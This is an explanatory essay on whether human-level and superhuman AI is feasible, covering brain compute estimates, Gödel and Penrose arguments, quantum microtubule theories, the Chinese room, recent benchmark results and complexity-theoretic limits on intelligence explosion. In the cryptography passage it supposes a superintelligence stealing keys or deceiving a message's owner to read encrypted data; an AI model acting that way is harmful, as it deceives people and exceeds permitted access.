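The brain's speed gives a rough estimate of the compute that goes into human learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's mechanistic range would put the total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

AI developers have already passed the central estimate of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest training runs of 2025 at up to about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 human lifetimes. The brain's lifetime total is still out of reach only if the brain needs far more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, for instance, the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP.

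The systems from these runs beat most people at many tasks, but they need many more examples to learn than people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The gap is wider in language. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would meet about 330 million in thirty years, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

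People also get data from their senses, but this probably explains only some of the difference. If the senses deliver 10⁹ bits per second, they deliver about 10¹⁸ bits in thirty years, thousands of times more than the text Llama 3 learned from. But most of that data is repetitive, and people born blind miss a large part of it and still learn to reason and speak.

Evolution may explain part of the rest. A newborn's brain already has a general layout, rules by which its synapses change, and drives that direct its attention. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP includes the computation a brain does with this design, but not the evolutionary search that produced it, which took hundreds of millions of years. An AI developer who uses the same amount of compute with a worse learning method should expect a system that learns less well.

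However, the genome is too small to contain much detailed knowledge. Its three billion letters hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at five bits each would take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 80,000 times as many. Evolution must therefore have supplied something fairly compact, more like a learning algorithm than an encyclopedia. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find an equally good algorithm, though a short program can still be very hard to discover.

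These compute comparisons are best used to test whether hardware alone rules out human-level AI, and on the central estimates it does not. They cannot be used to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because they do not measure how close present learning methods are to the brain's.

### Room above the human level

The brain evolved under constraints that an engineer would not face. Carlsmith lists several, including limits on volume, energy and genome size, and slow, unreliable components. Evolution also had to modify existing structures and could not redesign the brain from scratch.

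Biology severely limits the human brain's size and energy use. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The adult brain already uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, and if the neurons in its cortex fired 13 times a second on average, they would need more energy than the entire body uses. A data centre can draw millions of times more power than a brain and can be as large as its owner can afford, although signal delays grow with its size.

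The greatest difference may be that developers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, while nobody can copy a brain. It takes more than twenty years to produce a scientist, and whatever scientists haven't taught or written down is lost when they die. If one AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators like the one above has the raw speed to run 200,000 copies, each with everything the original learned.

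This makes a strong case that machines could exceed people in speed and in numbers. The case that they could also think better is weaker, because nobody knows how much smarter a larger or less constrained brain would be. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, so size alone is not enough. But evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, and people started doing mathematics and physics very recently in evolutionary terms. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first brains able to do science were also close to the best that physics allows.

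### Whether the brain is already near-optimal

Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that there is less room for improvement than this suggests, at least in hardware. He thinks the brain is so close to physical limits that a designer could not make it much faster, more efficient or better at moving data without making it worse in some other way. If he is right, AI developers will have made most of the possible hardware gains by the time their machines match the brain's efficiency, and an AI system that redesigned its own chips would have little left to improve.

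The brain's energy use seems at first to contradict him. If 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses each second and the brain uses 20 watts, each crossing takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 70 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at body temperature. A 1998 study that Carlsmith cites similarly found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum.

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell objects that the single-bit minimum is the wrong standard, because a synapse performs an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch. He also argues that most of the energy goes on moving signals along wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes his criticism of Yudkowsky but rejects his thermodynamic analysis.

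Cannell proposed a minimum energy for sending a bit a given distance, but one critic gave the example of an ordinary coaxial cable that would lose less. The dispute led to a contest to check his claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome. The organiser began sympathetic to Cannell and ended much more sceptical, though he still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. Cannell may therefore be right that neurons are a good design given what biology has to work with, but he has not established that physics forbids a much better one.

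Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, thinks the question makes little practical difference. A machine that needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 20 dollars an hour, which is less than a skilled researcher's pay. An AI company could afford to run many such machines even if chips never became more efficient.

Cannell's essay also sets aside the efficiency of the brain's software. He and Byrnes agree that much of the brain is a general-purpose learning system, but Byrnes doubts that it learns the way present AI does. If a better learning method exists, machines could improve a great deal without new hardware, as a software-driven explosion would require.

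### Copying a brain directly

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the need to discover how the brain learns. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it, and the simulation should behave like the original. But they have not managed this even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They have had a map of its connections since 1986, yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

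Mapping has since advanced much faster than simulation. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The MICrONS project followed in 2025 with a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

A wiring diagram also lacks much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. Even complete data might not be enough to work out which details matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could record and alter any part. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

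Someone who emulates a brain without knowing which details matter has to copy more of them, and the computation required rises steeply. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a human emulation would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second if groups of neurons could be treated as units, and 10⁴³ if it had to follow individual molecules. Most people at a workshop on the subject expected it to need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. With the accelerator used as an example above, 10¹⁸ would take 500 chips and 10²⁵ would take five billion.

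## Arguments that human cognition cannot be reproduced by a computer

Estimates of the brain's computing power matter only if a computer can do the brain's work. Several philosophers and scientists deny that it can, for reasons ranging from mathematical logic to how people learn to drive. If any of them is right, machines could not match human cognition in the work that matters for AI research, and the first premise of the case for an intelligence explosion fails.

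### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The best-known argument starts from a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, precise enough for a machine to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system S that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the denial of G. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

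The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of a mind. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a human mind can do. It works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine cannot prove.
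3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so the mind is not a machine at all.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences forever would be following a finite rule, so it would have a Gödel sentence of its own.

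A superintelligence could exist even if Lucas were completely right. He wanted to prove that minds and machines are different, not that minds are superior. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he admitted that the question it fails on is trivial.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning proves only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional too. To go beyond S and conclude that G is true, a person must also know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to describe the person's own mathematical ability, so they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either. According to the Internet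 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas even before the 1961 paper appeared.

Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove anything, but people do not believe just anything. Still, a contradiction could go unnoticed in someone's beliefs without affecting the rest, and even experts can overlook errors for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the flaw until 1890. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the system describing a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence.

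The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and gave it a new form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle accept as beyond doubt. A mathematician who assumes "I am F" could conclude that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", would then also be sound, so its Gödel sentence would be true. Since F′ contains the same assumption, it should be able to deduce that sentence too. By Gödel's theorem it cannot, so the mathematician is not F.

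Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this version of the argument much more interesting than the older one, but he rejected its claim that we know our own reasoning to be sound. He argued that such knowledge leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) avoided the contradiction by considering only statements that a particular computation never halts. He also distinguished individual mathematicians' correctable mistakes from the ideal standard of proof they try to meet. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse with it.

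The warning is too strong, because engineers can rely on arithmetic that has always worked, even without a guarantee that human reasoning is free of hidden contradictions. Penrose conceded that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational even if their ideal is not, though he thought this left unexplained how they get so close to the ideal. To do research, an AI system only has to match real mathematicians.

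Penrose also answered the objection that the mind's algorithm is too complicated to know. Even if nobody understands a trained AI system, its builders know the procedure that produced it and could in principle derive a formal system from that procedure. This is a good point about complexity, but knowing the procedure does not show that everything the system asserts is true, and present AI systems plainly assert many false things. Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can assert. A chatbot can write out a Gödel sentence and call it true, just as a student can, but neither has a proof of their own consistency.

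### Quantum processes in neurons

If human thought is not computable, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. A computer can simulate known quantum mechanics, although often very slowly, so Penrose proposed new physics. In quantum mechanics an object can be in a superposition, a blend of two arrangements. Penrose suggested that a superposition collapses by itself after a time of about ħ/*E*, where *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) states that the original theory needed superpositions that last about 25 milliseconds.

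The main difficulty is that the brain is warm and wet. When a water molecule or an ion collides with a particle in a superposition, it carries away information about where the particle is, and this destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once, and a collision with any one of them would destroy the superposition. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that such a state would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules he calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is still at least ten billion times shorter than the milliseconds in which neurons work.

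In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons, which play no part in the Penrose–Hameroff theory, but objected that his microtubule calculation was about a different theory. In that theory, a wave travelling along the tube is in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. In theirs, each protein is in two shapes at once, which differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short for the original theory. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, they had to assume that a gel around the microtubules keeps the nearby water ordered. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the reverse of what physicists observe, but *Quantum Models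 of Mind* finds a mistake in how they treated temperature.

Experiments have since given the theory some indirect support. Ma and Wang describe measurements in which light energy moved further along microtubules than a simple classical model predicts, and anaesthetics shortened that distance. Most of this work used microtubules outside a living brain, and Ma and Wang want independent laboratories to repeat it.

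*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules. However, all the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have grown used to the anaesthetic. Four rats that had not received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of a long series of sessions. The researchers estimate that tolerance could account for about 40 seconds of the increase in the treated rats. Even if the drug caused the rest, this would link microtubules to anaesthesia without showing that quantum states are involved.

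Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, is more confident. He co-authored the rat study, and he also cites brain scans of people as direct evidence of a large quantum state. *Conscious active inference II* reports that the signal in these scans was related to short-term memory and being awake, but that another researcher has challenged the quantum interpretation.

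Finding a quantum computer in the brain would not be enough for Penrose's argument. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve all the same problems. Engineers are also learning to build quantum computers. Penrose needs a law of physics that no computer can simulate, and he admitted that this theory "has yet to be discovered".

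### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In their view, engineers can build a machine that does what a mind does only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the mind's behaviour. Such models exist for planets and engines, whose parts interact in fixed ways. But the brain and body form a complex system. Its parts change how they interact, its behaviour depends on its whole history and surroundings, and it keeps producing new kinds of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can write adequate equations for such a system.

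They think the problem also applies to machine learning. A model trained on data is reliable only if new cases resemble the old ones, but the mix of cases that a complex system produces changes over time. In a conversation, for example, either speaker can change the subject, the purpose or even the meaning of a word, so no collection of past conversations is representative of future ones. Scientists have not yet managed to simulate even the worm *C. elegans*, which seems to support this argument.

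This is a good argument against copying a particular mind, but AI developers instead choose a measure of success and train a system until it does well by that measure. Nobody has to write down how people do the same task. Evolution also produced minds without a model of the mind, and people talk to each other without being able to predict what the other person will say.

The point about data is more serious, because learned systems tend to perform worse the more a situation differs from their training. But a human brain also learns from a limited sample of a changing world and still handles many new situations, so limited data cannot make general intelligence impossible. How well a learning system handles new situations is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it.

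### Skill and the body

Early AI researchers tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this would fail because skilled people do not follow rules. He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of a learner driver, who changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, and an experienced driver, who feels when to change. A rule also needs further rules for when it applies, and those need rules in turn. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and share a way of life, so some things matter to them and others do not.

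Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules, which never acquired much common sense. Neural networks are different because they learn skills from examples instead of being given rules. Dreyfus acknowledged this in a 1992 edition of his book, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a similar body and similar needs. However, developers can train networks on what people have written, drawn and filmed, which contains much of what matters to people with bodies. A body is also less important for AI research, which is mostly done on computers, than for nursing or repairing a roof.

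### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out the answers the rules call for and passes them back, so the people outside think he speaks Chinese fluently. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) explains that Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the theory that the mind is software running on the brain.

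Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so it gives no reason to think that a computer could not do so. If somebody asked the room how to build a better computer chip and followed its advice, the chip would work whether or not anyone in the room understood the question.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to machine consciousness. Only three concern the outputs a system can produce from its inputs. The other eleven concern how the system works inside or what it is made of, so someone could accept any of them and still expect machines to outdo people at science.

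### What machines have since done

Penrose expected computers to fail in ways that people could observe. He wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually expose a computer that had no genuine understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. Penrose did not believe that a computer could really talk in the robot's easy, intelligent-sounding way, but chatbots now do so every day.

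Mathematics is a harder test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before.

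On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to check that the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims, and mathematicians have not yet independently verified the collection. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

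Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the FrontierMath scores are strong evidence that computers can do advanced mathematics. They do not refute Lucas's conclusion, because the logic behind Lean has a Gödel sentence like any other consistent system of its kind. They also leave open whether the model understands its proofs.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument because it measures how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The player is given a small computer game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent.

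In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Some of the ability therefore depends on the software around the model, but even the lower score is strong evidence that a learned system can work out unfamiliar rules.

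The games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike an open-ended conversation. They also take place on a screen, so a high score is weak evidence of the skills that interested Dreyfus most, such as driving a car, where a mistake can injure somebody.

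## Problems that stay hard for any computer

Some problems are hard for every computer, whatever it is made of. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly, however long the program runs. A problem is intractable if a program can always find the answer, but the time or memory it needs grows so steeply with the size of the problem that large cases are impractical to solve. More computing power does not help with undecidable problems and helps only a little with intractable ones.

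The same results apply to people, unless the Gödelian arguments about minds are right. So these problems would count against superintelligence only if a machine had to solve them to be far more capable than people.

### Undecidable problems

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would read the text of any program P and use H to check whether P would stop when given its own text as input. D would then loop forever if H's output was yes, and stop if it was no. So when given its own text, D would loop if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would loop. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

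The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual cases are easy. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly stop. Programmers who need certainty can write their programs in a form that makes stopping obvious, for instance by using a fixed number of repetitions.

Other problems are impossible for the same reason. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which measures how much pattern the data contains. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* explains that anyone who could always calculate this length could also solve the halting problem. The obvious method is to try all programs in order of length, but some of them keep running, and there is no general way to know whether they will finish. An ordinary file compressor can still find a short description, and a better one can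 find a shorter one, but no program can confirm in every case that a description is the shortest.

### An ideal reasoner that no computer can run

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect learner. AIXI repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that fit it. It picks the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future.

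The learning part of this definition comes from Solomonoff, and it predicts extremely well. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare it with a predictor that already knows the true probabilities. If that predictor makes *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus a fixed multiple of √*E*. For example, if *E* is 10,000, it makes at most that multiple of 100 extra errors.

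No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. Some uncomputable quantities are "limit computable": a program can keep revising its guess and will eventually get as close as anyone likes, although nobody can tell when. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI in its usual form is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that keeps refining its estimates can't establish that two numbers are equal rather than very close. They found a limit-computable version by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and changing how AIXI values the future. That still doesn't show how to build a working machine, because the program never signals that its answer has become good enough.

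People do not compute AIXI either. To surpass them, a machine only has to make better choices than they do. Chess shows how far human play can be from perfect play. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. At one game per operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would need about 2 × 10⁶⁹ seconds to check them all. Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

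Researchers have also built rough approximations of AIXI. One from 2011 learned noughts and crosses and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. These games are very simple, so the approximation is only weak evidence that AIXI is a good starting point for engineers. AIXI's uncomputability is not evidence against other designs.

### How cost grows with size

For intractable problems, what matters is how the cost depends on the size of the problem, *n*, which might be the number of cities on a route or of variables in a formula. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100, and its owner then gets a million times more compute:

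| Cost grows as | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| *n*³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 100 | 245 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 120 |

Suppose a computer can run a million times more steps in the same time. If the number of steps a problem needs grows as *n*³, where *n* is the problem's size, the largest solvable problem becomes 100 times bigger, because 100³ is a million. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, it doubles with each extra unit of size. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so the largest solvable problem grows by only about 20 units, whatever its original size.

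The table also shows how much a better algorithm can help. If an algorithm solved the problem in 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the original computer could handle size 727 or so instead of 100. That is a far bigger gain than a million times more hardware would bring, even though the number of steps still grows exponentially. But such an algorithm may not exist for some problems.

Many important problems are "NP-hard". A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

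### Typical cases and good-enough answers

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is about solving its worst cases exactly. A standard example of an NP-hard problem is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, far too many to check one by one. But in 2006 a team of mathematicians used software that could rule out huge groups of routes at once, and proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a circuit-design problem. A delivery company could usually accept a route one per cent longer than the shortest, which is much easier to find.

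Mathematical research depends on heuristics too, since nobody could find a long proof by trying every possible text. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes a test on the problem of how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, researchers gave the problem to a model that predated the announcement and had no web access. Their system generated ideas, worked one out and reviewed the result. It produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials, using about 107,000 tokens on average. The researchers chose the problem knowing that AI could solve it, so the perfect record is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed. But it shows that a search through a huge space of possible proofs can be short.

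*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume human abilities must be tractable, because a brain has limited resources and must answer in a realistic time. So general intelligence cannot require exact solutions to large intractable problems.

Some problems, however, are hard in nearly every case, and cryptographers look for them. A common form of encryption uses 256-bit keys, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Lloyd's machine would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try them all at one key per operation. A superintelligence that wanted to read an encrypted message would do better to steal the key, deceive its owner or look for a flaw in the method, since nobody has proved that there is none.

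### The limits of prediction

Weather is hard to forecast because it is chaotic, which means small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every two days, making measurements a million times more accurate would keep forecasts useful for only about 40 days longer, because 20 doublings multiply an error by about a million. Exponential growth (2ⁿ) is again the obstacle, but forecasting is limited by measurement as well as compute.

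In the real atmosphere, errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster and then spread to larger ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. Machines can still improve on existing methods within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast made ten-day forecasts in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested.

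Forecasts of economies and politics may have similar limits, though nobody has measured how fast errors in political forecasts double. But control can sometimes replace prediction. An engineer can balance a pole upright without knowing which way it would fall, by correcting each small tilt as it appears. A superintelligence could control some chaotic systems this way if it could observe them closely and act quickly enough.

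Two machines also cannot both predict each other perfectly. Suppose each chooses heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If both could predict perfectly, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would reverse the first's, but the choices cannot both match and differ. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* gives a general proof based on work by the physicist David Wolpert. The proof does not depend on how the machines work, so two rival superintelligences could still surprise each other, however much computing power they had.

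### The Ingenia theorem

The most direct attempt to use complexity theory to argue against the feasibility of human-level AI comes from cognitive science. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can tractably build a human-like system by learning from data. They accept that thought is a form of computation, but argue that the right program is hard to find, even if it would run quickly.

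In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them, and the data contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The program she is looking for must fit in a given amount of memory.

The standard of success is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program *A* has to do slightly better:

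Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies inputs with yes-or-no labels and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

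1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
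5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M does not exist.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human but will go wrong in a vast number of situations. They extend this to general abilities such as reasoning and language. They hold this view despite impressive results because they expect more rigorous tests to expose how these systems differ from humans.

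### Guerzhoy's objection

The second step is the weak one. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that M only has to learn from human behaviour, whereas the proof gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on examples from other sources. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

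The same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

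He compares the mistake to a confusion about logical formulas. Deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to make it true is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if every clause contains only two variables. To show that a particular formula is hard, someone has to look at that formula. Likewise, showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires looking at human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences.

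One possible repair assumes that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes examples of every kind. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People use pen and paper for long calculations, and including the written steps in the data may make learning much easier. Leaving them out can make learning impossible, but in an uninteresting way, just as nobody can predict a coded message without its secret key.

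Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Van Rooij had stressed on social media that the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is too weak, since it still allows strings of nonsense and the outputs of cryptographic functions. His objection is convincing, and it means the proof does not support the claim about AI. He acknowledges that it does not prove the opposite, so human behaviour could still be intractable to learn for some other reason.

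Even a repaired theorem would have limited consequences. It would describe how the required computation grows as situations get longer, but not how much is required at the lengths people deal with. It would also concern imitating people, which a superintelligence doesn't have to do. A chess program, for example, would play worse if it always made human-like moves.

### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorems in their simplest form, all learning methods do equally well on new cases, averaged over every possible problem. This seems to undermine any general-purpose learner. Suppose a learner has to label each of the eight three-digit binary strings "yes" or "no", and has seen the labels of five. There are eight ways to label the other three. If all eight ways are equally likely, every strategy gets an average of 1.5 labels right, including one that always answers "yes".

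But the average covers mostly worlds without any pattern, where past experience is useless. In our world, nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and an object looks much the same in the left half of a picture as in the right. Convolutional neural networks, which are designed to recognise images, have the second pattern built in as an assumption, and this helps them learn from photographs. Guerzhoy notes that some good model exists for any particular computable function. The theorems therefore leave open whether a learner with the right assumptions could match human thought, though nobody has proved that engineers will find those assumptions.

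A related theorem is that no optimisation method beats all others across every problem. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also lists exceptions, including problems in continuous spaces and "coevolutionary" problems, in which candidate solutions compete with one another, as when a program learns a game by playing against itself. The theorems exclude only a learner that is best in every conceivable world, and the human brain is not such a learner either.

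### Whether complexity limits self-improvement

Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that computational complexity would quickly stop it. If a better AI system has to solve larger cases of problems whose computing time grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, a millionfold gain in efficiency raises the largest n it can handle by only about 20. Each generation would then be barely more capable than the one before.

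The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this argument depends on many doubtful premises. For instance, it ignores constant factors. A program that runs a thousand times faster is very useful even if its running time grows at the same rate as problems get larger. An AI system might also obtain more resources, such as extra computers. And a small advantage in ability can have large effects. A player who wins 60 per cent of games has about a 98 per cent chance of winning a 101-game match.

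A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* thinks complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the average computation needed to find an approximate answer. The correction is fair, since some problems are hard even to approximate. But nobody has shown that designing better AI systems is one of them, and researchers have already made AI algorithms far more efficient without finding the best possible method. Complexity theory alone can't establish whether further gains will become too expensive, because that depends on the returns to research.

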